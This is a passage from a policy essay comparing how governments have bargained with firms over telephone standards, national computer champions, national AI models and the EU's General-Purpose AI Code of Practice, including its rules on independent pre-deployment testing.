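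France received some technical concessions, but the participants disagree about their value. A Swedish engineer quoted in Ericsson's *All agreed* called the French changes "one or two trivial improvements". Dupuis thinks one French request, having calls jump between frequencies to avoid interference, saved GSM from being quickly overtaken by a rival technology. The Nordic countries also gave up their preferred method of encoding the signal, although only Alcatel lost the main argument.

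### Promising to buy a system that did not exist

Even with an agreed design, manufacturers would not build factories without orders, and operators would not order equipment if their neighbours might choose something else. Temple and his colleagues therefore wrote a memorandum, which about fifteen operators signed in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. The memorandum committed them to build their next networks to the common standard and open them in 1991. In *GSM MOU*, Temple (2007) describes its main effect as creating a market. A manufacturer could now expect sales in over a dozen countries, and operators could expect their customers' phones to work abroad.

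The memorandum was voluntary, but governments backed it with radio frequencies, which mobile networks need and only governments can grant. In June 1987 the European Community adopted a directive that required member states to reserve nine megahertz in each direction exclusively for the new system by the start of 1991 (European Union, 1987). The UK Government (1987) told the two British operators that they would share 400 channels, so that they could sign the memorandum "with confidence". An operator that chose another system would have had to find other frequencies.

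The operators then bought together. According to Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser (2013), in *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication*, engineers finished about 3,000 pages of specifications in time for the operators to ask for bids in 1988, and the operators signed ten contracts that autumn. Hillebrand and colleagues call this the point of no return. Nearly two years later, the European Commission still described GSM as a system "which does not yet exist" in a competition ruling on a partnership between Alcatel and Nokia, *Commission Decision of 27 July 1990* (1990). Operators started most of the networks in 1992 or later, a year behind schedule.

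Funk and Methe (2001), in *Market- and committee-based mechanisms in the creation and diffusion of global industry*, similarly argue that governments could influence mobile standards by changing both a system's actual number of users and the number firms expected it to have. GSM fits the coordination game described earlier. The memorandum made each firm more confident that the others would adopt the standard, and the reserved frequencies made that commitment believable.

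Compared with the national systems of 1985, GSM is strong evidence that the bargain changed the technology's direction. Alcatel had a finished proposal and political support, yet it gave up its design and joined Nokia and the German company AEG to make GSM equipment. The agreement steered Alcatel but gave Ericsson the kind of system it wanted. *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks* (Bach 2000) stresses how much the single standard enlarged the market for European manufacturers.

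Two things limit the lesson for corporatist bargaining. First, manufacturers had no seats on the committee until 1987, when the main choices were already largely settled. They built test systems and lobbied their governments, but their customers made the bargain. The electronics companies that drafted ESPRIT had far more control. Second, competition also contributed to the result. Governments licensed second operators, and Temple singles out Mannesmann, a new private operator in Germany that pushed hard for phones because it had no older network to fall back on. The result might have come more slowly if every signatory had been a secure monopoly.

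### Planning the energy transition with energy companies

The Dutch government's aim was more ambitious than that of either telephone project. Its national environmental plan of 2001 adopted "transition management", a method that Jan Rotmans, René Kemp and other researchers had developed for changes that take a generation or more. A small group of innovators agrees on a vision, such as a clean energy supply in 2050. The group chooses several routes to that goal, runs experiments on each and revises the vision as results come in. The method suits a state that does not know which technology will succeed, because it keeps several in development.

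The Ministry of Economic Affairs applied this method to energy. It created platforms on subjects such as biomass, gas and electricity, where companies, researchers and officials proposed routes and experiments. The head of Shell's Dutch business chaired a task force to draw up the overall strategy. Members could agree much more easily on trying new things, which cost little and threatened nobody, than on closing old ones.

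Florian Kern and Adrian Smith, in *Restructuring energy systems for sustainability?* (2008), concluded that the Dutch energy project would not do enough to change the structure of the energy system. It had attracted wide support and investment, but was at risk of being captured by the established energy industry. Carolyn Hendriks, in *On inclusion and network governance* (2008), found that the project's networks were made up mostly of people from business, government and research, with little room for consumers or other citizens. She doubted that the participants had any right to decide on changes to the energy system for everyone else.

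The designers had several answers. In *Detour ahead* (2008), Rotmans and Kemp replied to similar criticism from other scholars that they had never claimed anyone could control a transition, only influence its speed and direction. They also saw transition management as an addition to ordinary politics, which would still set taxes and laws. And their method called for innovators who would look beyond the interests of their own organisations, so a platform full of industry delegates was a poor example of it. That last reply is a fair defence of the theory but a weaker defence of the policy, because a ministry that needs companies to pay for the experiments will usually invite the companies that have money.

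Events outside the platforms mattered more. In 2006 the government abruptly closed its main subsidy for new renewable electricity projects, and did not open a replacement until 2008. In 2009 Dutch provinces and municipalities sold two of the largest energy companies, Essent and Nuon, to German and Swedish buyers. Energy companies went ahead with three new coal-fired power stations, which opened in the mid-2010s. Renewable sources still supplied only about 4% of the country's energy in 2010.

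The platforms may still have added some experiments, and the contacts may have helped later projects. But the companies' largest investments went where they would probably have gone anyway, and the consensus gave the state no way to stop them. The state could do that through legislation, and in 2019 the Dutch parliament passed a law that bans burning coal for electricity from 2030.

### What the state could refuse

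The three cases differ most in what happened when a firm and the state wanted different things.

| | AXE | GSM | Dutch energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Televerket bought most Swedish exchanges | Operators in over a dozen countries bought together | Subsidies for experiments |
| Standards | Televerket's requirements, alongside Ericsson's | One design, with frequencies reserved for it | Shared visions that bound nobody |
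| Ability to say no | Buy from NEC | Refuse Alcatel's design | Planning and environmental law, largely outside the talks |
| Plan a firm gave up | AKE for local and mobile exchanges | Alcatel's wideband system | None that is clear |

Purchases alone do not explain the pattern in the table, because Televerket was already Ericsson's largest customer in 1956, when their first joint board achieved so little. By 1972, Televerket also had engineers inside the project who could judge Ericsson's cost estimates, and there was a specific decision to make between two designs. Without those engineers, it would have had to trust the company's advice. The Dutch ministry also had the power to refuse, since power stations need permits, but it did not make permits part of the bargain.

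The cases also differ in how much the state asked for. In both telephone projects, manufacturers were asked to sell a better version of what they already sold and were offered a large market in return. The Dutch government wanted energy companies to write off power stations and gas networks that still earned money. Even a state with Televerket's buying power might have struggled to persuade them, so the results did not differ only because of what each state had to offer.

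### Computing without a monopoly customer

State telephone monopolies have mostly disappeared. Britain sold just over half of British Telecom in 1984, and Televerket sold its last shares in Ellemtel to Ericsson in 1995. In most countries, general-purpose computing never had a state customer comparable to these monopolies. The American government came closest in the early 1950s, before its share of the market shrank.

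Sweden tried the same approach in computing, where Televerket had no monopoly. The state and the aircraft maker Saab formed a joint computer company in 1971, which became part of a larger firm, Datasaab. Ericsson took over Datasaab in the early 1980s. Ioannidis reports that the venture into office computers went so badly that it threatened Ericsson's telephone business, and Nokia bought the division in 1988. The partners were much the same as for AXE, and the technology overlapped. But businesses, not Televerket, chose which office computers to buy. The new business also faced much larger foreign competitors, so the lack of a guaranteed customer only partly explains the failure.

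A government's influence as a customer depends heavily on its share of a company's sales. Suppose a company sells goods worth 100 a year and a government wants a design change that would cost the company 10. If the government buys 60, the company will make the change to keep the order. If it buys 3, the company would lose less by giving up the order. The government could then get the change only by paying for it or by finding other customers who want it.

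No GSM operator was large enough to set a European standard alone, but together they were. Governments could likewise join forces to buy computing or AI services. They would need to want nearly the same product, as the operators did, and be willing to wait for it. They would also need control over something like the radio frequencies to keep members from switching to a cheaper alternative. Governments do control some things that AI developers need, including permits for data centres, connections to the electricity grid and access to public records. But different authorities, many of them local, hold most of these powers, and a company that finds one authority difficult can often build elsewhere.

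States still buy on a large scale in defence, schools and, in many countries, health care. A national health service could refuse any diagnostic tool that its doctors cannot check, and suppliers would have to take that requirement into account. But it would be setting conditions of use in one sector, for tools based on general models that companies had built mainly for other customers.

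## Countries behind the leaders: national computers and national AI models

Televerket could bargain over telephone exchanges because Ericsson was already a capable exporter. Few governments that wanted a computer industry in the 1960s had a firm like that. IBM held about 70% of the world market, and most of its rivals were American too. Britain, France and West Germany each tried to make their own producers competitive. The British government pushed its companies into a merger, the French government gave most of the orders itself, and the West German government mostly paid companies that already dominated the domestic industry. South Korea, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland have recently faced a similar gap in AI and have also chosen quite different methods from one another.

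Much of the urgency in the 1960s came from a 1967 book by the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber. *Who is Leading Innovation?* (Homberg, 2017) describes how he drew on expert reports about Europe's technological lag and told a mass readership that computers were the major battle of an industrial war. The fear was genuine, but *The rhetoric of Americanisation* (Reid, 2007) argues that groups within British government and industry also tried to use talk of "falling behind" for their own purposes. Governments then adopted much the same policies, encouraging mergers, buying from domestic firms and paying for research, usually with one or two national champions in mind.

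### Britain merges its computer makers

In 1968 Harold Wilson's Labour government used a new law, the Industrial Expansion Act, to bring the main British computer makers together as International Computers Limited (ICL). According to the Science Museum Group's *International Computers Limited*, former shareholders of the largest company, ICT, held 53.5% of ICL. The electronics firms Plessey and English Electric held 18% each, and the state held the remaining 10.5%.

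According to Hansard (1968), the British parliamentary record, the state promised £17 million over five years, with £13.5 million for research grants and £3.5 million for the shares. This was less generous than it sounds, because the government paid only a tenth of the share price at the start and owed the rest in 1972.

*A Brief History of ICL* quotes Sir Arthur Humphreys, ICL's first managing director, as saying that the government wanted the merger and that ministers used a combination of stick and carrot, which Tony Benn, the technology minister, called a "golden rod". Humphreys recalled that "the rod caused some pain and the gold contribution was miniscule." On his account, the state steered the industry by changing its structure against some resistance and at little cost. But British computer makers had been merging for a decade, and ICL was the last step in that series, so a merger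 on different terms might have come anyway.

Public orders were probably worth more to ICL than the grants. The Australian Computer Society's history of computing (ACS) reports that ICL won 97.6% of the British government's computer orders in its first year, and that this share all but vanished after Edward Heath's Conservative government opened the orders to competition. The Conservatives still did not abandon the company, which suggests that a state finds it hard to let a champion it created fail, even when a different party is in power. One of their ministers told parliament, in Hansard's *International Computers Limited*, that the state had put about £30 million into the group since January 1969, roughly £17 million more than the £12.7 million or so in the 1968 agreement.

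ICL sold its own ranges of computers for decades. The telecommunications company STC took it over in 1984, according to the Computer History Museum, and Archives of IT records that Fujitsu bought 80% in 1990. Times Higher Education reported that ICL ended up assembling systems from Microsoft's products.

### France gives the orders

The French government had a more pointed grievance, because the United States had blocked the sale of a computer that France needed for its nuclear programme. The American company General Electric had also taken control of France's best-known computer maker, Machines Bull, after it ran into financial trouble. In *High-Technology Policies*, a five-country comparison for the American Enterprise Institute, the economist Richard Nelson points out that the government left Bull out of its plan for an independent industry, so the state had to build its national champion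 without the country's most important computer maker.

Plan Calcul began in 1966, and the following year the French government arranged the merger of two smaller firms into the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). The plan's published budgets were 450 million francs for 1967 to 1970 and 1,030 million for 1971 to 1975. Officials had hoped to start an ordinary business and avoid an "arsenal", in which the state pays for a product, directs the work and buys the result. *Plan Calcul* (2022), which draws on the programme's archives, concludes that the state ended up funding, directing and buying CII's work.

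The government also had limited control over what its own departments bought. According to Mounier-Kuhn, in *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*, large parts of the state sector kept buying from IBM, and in some places IBM increased its hold. The air force kept IBM by persuading ministers that changing the computers in its air-defence system would endanger national security. Civilian air traffic controllers had less influence and had to move to CII machines, which were incompatible with their existing ones. The strongest departments could refuse to buy from the national champion, even though their orders would have been its best advertisement.

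By the early 1970s CII needed a bigger market, and the French and German governments encouraged it to join Siemens and Philips. The three companies formed Unidata in 1973 to make a complete range of computers that could challenge IBM's. Van Walsum-Stachowicz describes slow decisions, diverging interests and growing mistrust. By 1974 it was clear that Unidata could survive only if its owners invested much more money.

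Quarrels among its member companies had weakened Unidata, but an order from the French government ended the alliance before the partners could decide its future. In May 1975 the government, under a new president, merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, the partly American successor to the company it had excluded nine years earlier. Siemens and Philips refused to share their plans with a firm tied to an American competitor, and Unidata fell apart. Time magazine noted that the state controlled only 24% of CII and reported the deal as the second American takeover of a French computer firm in two decades.

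Giving up independence did not save the state money. Between 1976 and 1980 the French state gave the merged company $440 million to buy out some of Honeywell's shares, cover losses and pay for research. At the exchange rates of the time, that was about 2 billion francs, more than the first two stages of Plan Calcul cost combined, though inflation accounts for some of the difference.

### West Germany pays the companies it has

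West Germany spent far more than France and dictated less. Homberg puts spending on its three data-processing programmes at about 3.7 billion marks between 1967 and 1977. Van Walsum-Stachowicz's budgets, which run to 1979, total nearly 4.4 billion. By her figures, the second programme, from 1971 to 1975, had about four times Plan Calcul's budget for the same years.

Siemens and AEG received 87% of the funding in the first programme and 68% in the second. Since AEG's computer business was in trouble, Siemens was effectively the national champion. The research ministry tried to combine the two into a single maker of large computers, but the plan failed, as did every other proposal for a "Deutsche Computer AG". Britain had managed such a merger with much less money, which suggests that the West German government had either less power over its companies or less will to use it.

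In Nelson's account of West German nuclear power, which relies on the work of Otto Keck, officials and government scientists pressed such companies to develop breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The companies took the contracts as long as the state paid, but declined when the ministry asked them to contribute. Their refusal made it clear that they had never expected breeders to pay off any time soon. They had been spending their own money on the American designs they thought they could sell. Japan's computer makers also declined when asked to help pay for the Fifth Generation project.

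By 1977 the magazine *Computerwoche* was asking the research minister, Hans Matthöfer, "Where are our billions?" Neither Siemens nor AEG had noticeably reduced IBM's lead. Nelson was less harsh. He thought the West German computer and chip industries had achieved no outstanding success but were significantly stronger than France's, and he noted that West German firms did best in industrial electronics, where they did not have to compete directly with the most advanced American products.

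Nixdorf, which made smaller machines for businesses, was probably the most successful West German computer maker of the 1970s. The ministry began to treat it as a second champion only in the mid-1970s, after it had become successful. This did little more than ratify Nixdorf's success, though it was also a sensible correction.

In 1975 the government also tried to find new firms by guaranteeing up to 75% of the losses of a venture capital company owned by 27 banks. Over its first 18 months the company received 600 applications, judged 167 worth examining and invested in three. By Homberg's count, eight of its nearly sixty eventual investments made a profit. Venture capital usually depends on a few large successes, so a low proportion of profitable investments doesn't by itself mean the company failed, but none of the eight grew into a firm comparable to IBM.

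| | Britain | France | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | £17 million promised in 1968, about £30 million spent by the early 1970s | 1.48 billion francs, 1967–75 | about 3.7 billion marks, 1967–77 |
| Main recipient | ICL | CII | Siemens, then AEG |
| Who decided | Ministers pushed the merger | Ministers chose the firm, the partners and many of the customers | The ministry set the budget, and the leading companies got most of it |
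| What became of it | Sold to STC in 1984 and mostly to Fujitsu in 1990 | Merged with Honeywell-Bull in 1975 | Ministry widened its support to Nixdorf and small firms |

East Germany took command much further. Its planners tried to avoid the cost of research by importing and copying finished designs, and expected to catch up within a few years. Homberg reports that East Germany was slower than West Germany to move into microelectronics, and that other Soviet bloc countries often refused to divide the work with it. But a Western embargo also cut East Germany off from the best equipment, and many of its skilled people had left for the West. The comparison counts against command, though it can't separate the effects of command from those of the country's other disadvantages.

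None of these programmes stopped Europe's decline in computing, and its share of the world computer market fell from about 24% in 1964 to 10% in 1980. Italy's experience makes it even harder to credit the programmes with much, because Italy ended up in roughly the same place without a plan. Its government had no policy of backing a national champion when Olivetti sold its computer business to General Electric in the 1960s. Olivetti returned to computers in the mid-1970s, became one of the main beneficiaries of a public research fund, and was among the twelve companies that drafted ESPRIT.

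### What the American state did differently

The United States had no plan for a computer industry either. Nelson finds no hint that anyone in the American government thought they were creating a major economic asset. The armed forces and the nuclear weapons laboratories wanted fast machines for their own use and paid for them on a scale that no European state matched. At least nineteen publicly funded projects built computers between 1945 and 1955. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) uses an estimate that federal money paid for 59% of the computer research at seven leading companies from 1949 to 1959.

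The prospect of government orders also led companies to invest their own money. IBM's managers forecast sales of 250 of its 650 computer, including 50 to the federal government, and those 50 influenced their decision to develop it fully. IBM eventually sold 1,800. The effect was clearer with chips. Texas Instruments developed the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one piece of silicon, largely with its own money because it expected the military to buy the result. Mowery compares the prospect of such orders to a prize. A company receives a prize only if it succeeds, but it receives a research grant, like those given to CII and Siemens, whether or not anybody wants the product.

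The American military was also willing to buy from firms it had never dealt with, while European defence ministries mostly bought from their established suppliers. In 1959 new chip companies received only 22% of federal research contracts in the field but made 63% of the industry's sales, partly because they could win military orders. American officials usually required a chip company to share its design with a second manufacturer, so that a failure at one factory would not delay a weapon. The rule also spread the technology among competitors, but a country that had just merged all its computer makers into one would have had no second manufacturer to share with.

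Procurement explains only part of the American lead. IBM had spent decades selling office machines to businesses and already had salesmen, factories and customers. The American market was also far larger than any in Europe.

The state's influence faded as its share of the market shrank. Flamm (2001), in *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research*, traces the federal share of research at computer hardware companies from about 60% in the 1950s to 22% in 1975, 6% in 1990 and 0.4% in 1997. In 1980 the Defense Department began a programme to push chip makers towards the very fast circuits its weapons needed. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years but spent nearly $900 million in ten. Mowery judges that the programme failed because commercial customers had come to dominate the market. The Pentagon had more money in 1980 than in 1955 and probably knew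 more about computers, but the companies no longer needed its orders. Supercomputer makers still needed them, and remained much easier to influence.

### Where followers have caught up

Some countries that started behind have succeeded, so being behind is not enough to explain the European results. Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 19% in 1975 to 28% in 1983. But its computer makers still held less than 10% of the world computer market in 1984, even though they were often the same firms as the chipmakers and had the support of the same ministry. Customers could change chip suppliers more easily than computer suppliers.

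Suppose a bank has spent 20 on writing programs that run only on IBM's machines. A national champion offers an equally good computer for 8, when IBM charges 10. Switching would save the bank 2 on the machine but require it to spend another 20 rewriting its programs, so it stays with IBM. To win the bank over, the champion would have to give the computer away and pay the bank as well. A television maker replacing an American memory chip with a Japanese one might spend only 0.5 on testing it, so it would switch to save 2. A better or cheaper chip could therefore win customers quickly, while a better computer won mainly those who had no programs yet. The French air force made a version of this argument when it insisted on keeping IBM.

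The European champions' home markets were also too small. Someone in the industry told van Walsum-Stachowicz that a company needed about 8% of the world market in digital products to break even, and West Germany, the largest market in the Community, accounted for only 6%. A West German champion that won half of its home market would have had 3% of the world's sales. To reach 8%, it would have needed more than 5% of sales outside West Germany, including in countries promoting their own champions. Each national programme therefore made the others less likely to succeed. Unidata was a reasonable answer to this problem, so its collapse mattered more than any single company's failure.

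European governments did catch up in airliners. Britain and France had lost a great deal of money on aircraft that their own officials had chosen, including the supersonic Concorde. Nelson thought they had learned from this by the late 1960s, when they and West Germany backed the Airbus consortium, because this time they built what European airlines said they wanted to buy. Writing in the 1980s, he doubted that Airbus would ever earn back its subsidies. It has since become the world's largest maker of airliners. Airbus had several home markets, worked closely with its customers and received government money for decades, and airlines could fly its planes alongside Boeing's. CII, by contrast, had about eight years, one home market and customers who could not easily switch suppliers.

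Success in these cases seems to have depended less on whether a government used command or consensus than on whether customers could switch to the follower's product at a reasonable cost and whether the follower could sell enough of it abroad. France commanded and failed with CII, but it also helped direct Airbus, which succeeded. West Germany consulted its companies and got a respectable industry that never threatened the leader.

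### National models in the 2020s

Switching between AI models is much easier than switching between computers was in 1970. People write instructions in ordinary language, and a company can often move an application to another model within days or weeks. This helps a follower find its first customers, but they can leave just as easily when a better foreign model appears. Costs at the frontier are also far higher than anything European governments contemplated. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025, or more than $200 million a day.

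South Korea has the most demanding of the new national programmes. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five consortia to build "sovereign" models, which the country controls and can run itself. The internet company Naver, the telephone company SK Telecom, the electronics group LG, the games company NC and a start-up called Upstage each led one, with other firms and universities as partners. The government set aside about 530 billion won ($390 million), an amount Microsoft was spending in less than two days. It asked for models that reached at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones, and planned to review the teams every six months until only two remained.

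In the first review, in January 2026, the ministry dropped two teams. NC's team scored too low. The ministry ruled that Naver's team had broken the requirement to build its model independently, because it used a ready-made image-processing component from the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver declined to try again when the ministry reopened the contest to fill a place. LG's model scored best. At about that time, it ranked among the world's ten strongest downloadable models, behind several Chinese ones and further behind the best American models, which are not available to download.

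Kenworthy doubted that associations could select among their own members. A contest avoids this problem because the state chooses and can point to published rules. It also gives officials a way to withdraw support from firms that do not deliver, which Japan's MITI lacked in the Fifth Generation project. The evidence that the programme steered firms is mixed. Naver, LG and SK Telecom had all built language models before it began, so some of the public money probably replaced their own. But Naver used a foreign component when it was free to choose, so the independence rule evidently required something that not all the firms would have done otherwise. The rule may still be unwise, since borrowing the best available parts is usually the quickest way for a follower to improve.

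Japan has relied more on agreement. In May 2025 its parliament passed a law to promote AI, which created a headquarters under the prime minister to draw up a national plan. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the law sets no fines for those that don't. The industry ministry had been paying for domestic developers' computing time since 2024, and several of the resulting models began as adaptations of foreign ones, such as Meta's Llama. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a much bigger plan to put about 1 trillion yen (over $6 billion) over five years into a new company that would build a very large domestic model. The partners were to include the technology investor SoftBank and the AI company Preferred Networks.

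MITI failed to create a single national computer company in the 1960s, so persuading several firms to join a national project would be an achievement for its successor. But SoftBank also committed about $30 billion to OpenAI in 2025, several times the proposed budget of the entire Japanese programme. If a firm's spending is a better guide to its priorities than its agreements are, SoftBank's main bet was on the American leader. Joining the national project costs SoftBank little and may well be useful to it, as was the case for Siemens and AEG.

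Sweden did not try to build a frontier model. A government commission under Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chief executive of Ericsson, reported in November 2024 and called for about 12.5 billion kronor ($1.1 billion) over five years. Most of its proposals concerned education, research, computing capacity and the use of AI in public services. The best-known Swedish project since then came from industry. In May 2025 Ericsson, the drug company AstraZeneca, the defence company Saab, the bank SEB and the Wallenberg family's investment company announced that they would buy and share an AI computing centre with equipment from the American chip maker Nvidia. Unlike Ericsson's AXE project with Televerket, the consortium had no public customer with its own engineers, so the companies were mainly pooling the cost of something they each wanted. The project fits Ding's argument that spreading a technology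 matters more than inventing it, but the state does not seem to have steered it.

Switzerland left its national AI model to its universities, which set the goals themselves. In September 2025 the two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and published the model, the training data and the methods, which hardly any company does. They used Alps, a supercomputer the state had already bought for science, so the extra cost was modest. On general knowledge, the larger version was roughly level with Llama models from the previous year. It was weaker in mathematics and programming, and far behind the best commercial models of the time.

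| | South Korea | Japan | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Science ministry | Government headquarters and industry ministry, with companies | An expert commission for public policy, companies for the computing centre | Public universities |
| Public money | 530 billion won | 1 trillion yen over five years (reported plan) | 12.5 billion kronor over five years (proposed) | Research funds and time on a public supercomputer |
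| Builders | Competing consortia | Several firms, perhaps one joint company | Five companies buying equipment together | Federal institutes and the supercomputing centre |
| Product | Models built without foreign parts | Domestic models, some adapted from foreign ones | Shared computing power | One fully open model |

Apertus is the least ambitious of the four programmes, and the state's contribution is probably clearest there. No Swiss company was about to publish a model of that size along with all its training data, so very little of this would have happened without public money. The state's contribution is harder to identify the more closely a programme resembles what companies already do, as with LG's models or the Swedish computing centre. But Apertus has to find users among researchers, public bodies and firms that care a great deal about openness, while the companies already have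 customers.

### What a second-best model is good for

Supporters of national programmes can reply that leadership was never a realistic aim, and that a country gains from being able to build a good enough product. European officials made this case for chips in the early 1980s, and van Walsum-Stachowicz collected their reasons. One was that engineers who had made chips knew how to use them. "You cannot just import chips and use them," a French official told her. Officials also feared that a country that made no chips risked high prices from a foreign cartel, sudden delays when a foreign government refused an export licence, and the loss of trade secrets to suppliers that were also competitors in other products. These risks were real. Japanese memory-chip makers did behave like a cartel in the mid-1980s, and France had already been refused a computer.

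The argument about prices depends on how many suppliers there are. Suppose the best foreign AI model is worth 100 a year to a country's public services, and a home-built one is worth 80 and costs 5 a year to keep up to date. If only one foreign company could supply the better model, it could charge almost 100. Once the home model exists, the company can charge at most 20, because at any higher price the country would switch. The country could then save up to 80 a year, less the 5 for upkeep, because of a model it never uses. The national programme would be an excellent investment even though its model scored lower on tests.

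Suppose instead that several foreign companies compete and the price is already 10. The home model no longer saves anything on price, but it still insures the country against losing access. If a foreign government cut off access, the country would get 80 from its own model instead of nothing, so 5 a year is worth paying if the chance of a cutoff is more than one in sixteen. Few governments would put the chance that high for an ally, though some might for a single supplier.

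Open models weaken both arguments. If a country can download a foreign model worth 80 and keep a copy on its own computers, nobody can raise the price or take it away, and building an equivalent at home would add little. Companies in China, France and the United States have published such models. The country would still depend on those companies for improvements, and would know less about how the models were trained than if it had trained its own. It might also want something they do not offer, such as good Swiss German or training data that lawyers and doctors can inspect. These are reasonable grounds for a modest programme like Apertus, but they don't obviously justify a race to reach 95% of the best foreign score.

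All four countries also rely on Nvidia's chips. A domestic model would keep running if foreign companies withdrew theirs, but if the United States stopped selling the chips, these countries could not keep training replacements for long. South Korea is better placed than the others because its companies make much of the world's advanced memory, which Nvidia needs. Its memory industry, built through decades of investment, probably gives it more bargaining power than any language model could.

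The argument for national projects that holds up best is that they build skills. Nelson concluded from his five countries that general strength in technical education mattered more than any programme for a particular industry. National projects can add to that strength, because few universities can afford to let people practise training large models. Hundreds of engineers learned about advanced computing at ICOT even though its machines found no buyers. But skilled people can leave, and AI companies abroad pay very well, so a small country may end up training engineers for the leaders.

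Time magazine saw the 1975 merger of France's CII as a surrender to the Americans. Van Walsum-Stachowicz describes it as the creation of a new national champion, since public money then went towards buying out Honeywell's shares. Without CII, the French government would have had less to offer Honeywell and might not have been able to buy its way back into Bull. On this reading, nine years of Plan Calcul gave the government bargaining power. That was expensive, and it is hard to know whether the government could have gained the same power for less by backing Bull in the first place.

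## Bargaining over rules for AI models: the EU Code of Practice

A government with no leading AI company can still set the terms on which foreign companies sell models in its market. The European Union tried this with the AI Act, a 2024 law whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Because the law states those rules only briefly, the European Commission organised a negotiation to work out the details, which produced the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The drafters published three versions before the final one, so we can compare each text with what companies asked for and what they already did.

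### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk", must also test them by state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

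CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that European product-safety laws like this one rely heavily on technical standards to fill in such details. No standards existed for these models, so the Code serves as a stopgap. Under Article 56 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the Commission's AI Office and a board of member states judge whether a code is adequate. The Commission may then approve it and give it "general validity" across the Union.

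Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. A company that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while one that refuses has to show that its own methods meet the same duties. However, the final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

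Article 56 also let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. The companies were therefore negotiating under the threat of imposed rules, which political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy", and they knew when the Commission could act on that threat.

### A thousand participants and a smaller room

Talks began online on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and groups representing authors and other rightsholders. The European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and the others on risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to chair the groups and write the text, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake,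 a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs could have no financial interest in the outcome. In ESPRIT, by contrast, the Round Table companies had drafted most of their own programme.

The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. They released the final text on 10 July, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they received 427 submissions before they started drafting, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

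Model developers also met the chairs separately in each round. The Commission justified these workshops by noting that developers were the Code's main addressees. The strongest criticism came in April 2025 from two campaign groups, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, in the latter's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Fifteen American companies, nearly half of those on the reported list, were invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations were not, and insiders said that they never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, participants typed questions in advance and voted on them, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

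Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. Both complaints can be right, since the developers were few but had more access. The open meetings resembled pluralist consultation, while the workshops were closer to corporatist bargaining because the companies in them would have to carry out the result.

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, was a Microsoft partner, and another, the think tank CEPS, had the largest technology companies among its paying members. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management whom the groups consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.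 According to the insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, which gave them some influence over what the chairs read but no say over the text.

### Testing by outsiders

Outside evaluation is the easiest provision to follow from draft to draft. The Act mentions it only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty by itself. The Code's first draft went further, and The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes its commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" for every model with systemic risk.

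The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) narrowed the requirement for outside testing in response to developers, who had told the chairs that there were too few qualified evaluators, that outside tests could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might turn into a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted stricter rules. The chairs kept the duty for companies that could not show that their model added no risk beyond models already on the market, or that lacked the expertise to judge. A company that searched in good faith and found no evaluator could test the model itself and explain why. It could also reject an evaluator's advice if it recorded the disagreement.

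The second draft also had numerical targets, called key performance indicators. For example, outside researchers were to get access to a released model within 30 days of asking and could publish 60 days after notifying the company. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, argued that giving evaluators ample time, engineering help, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond current norms. The third draft dropped all the indicators, though the chairs said they had strengthened the reporting duties in exchange.

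Compulsory outside evaluation was still "fiercely contested" in March 2025, according to the German think tank interface (2025). The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the requirement survived discussions about removing it. The final text requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, for a model demonstrably as safe as an existing one and for a company that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards.

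Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already let selected outsiders, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test some models before release. The companies chose when to do this and how much to show, and evaluators usually had little time and limited access. The Code turned this occasional practice into a default that the three companies need a reason to depart from. This is a modest form of steering, against the companies' stated wishes. How much it changes depends on what counts as "adequate" access, which the Code leaves rather vague.

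### Six risks, then four

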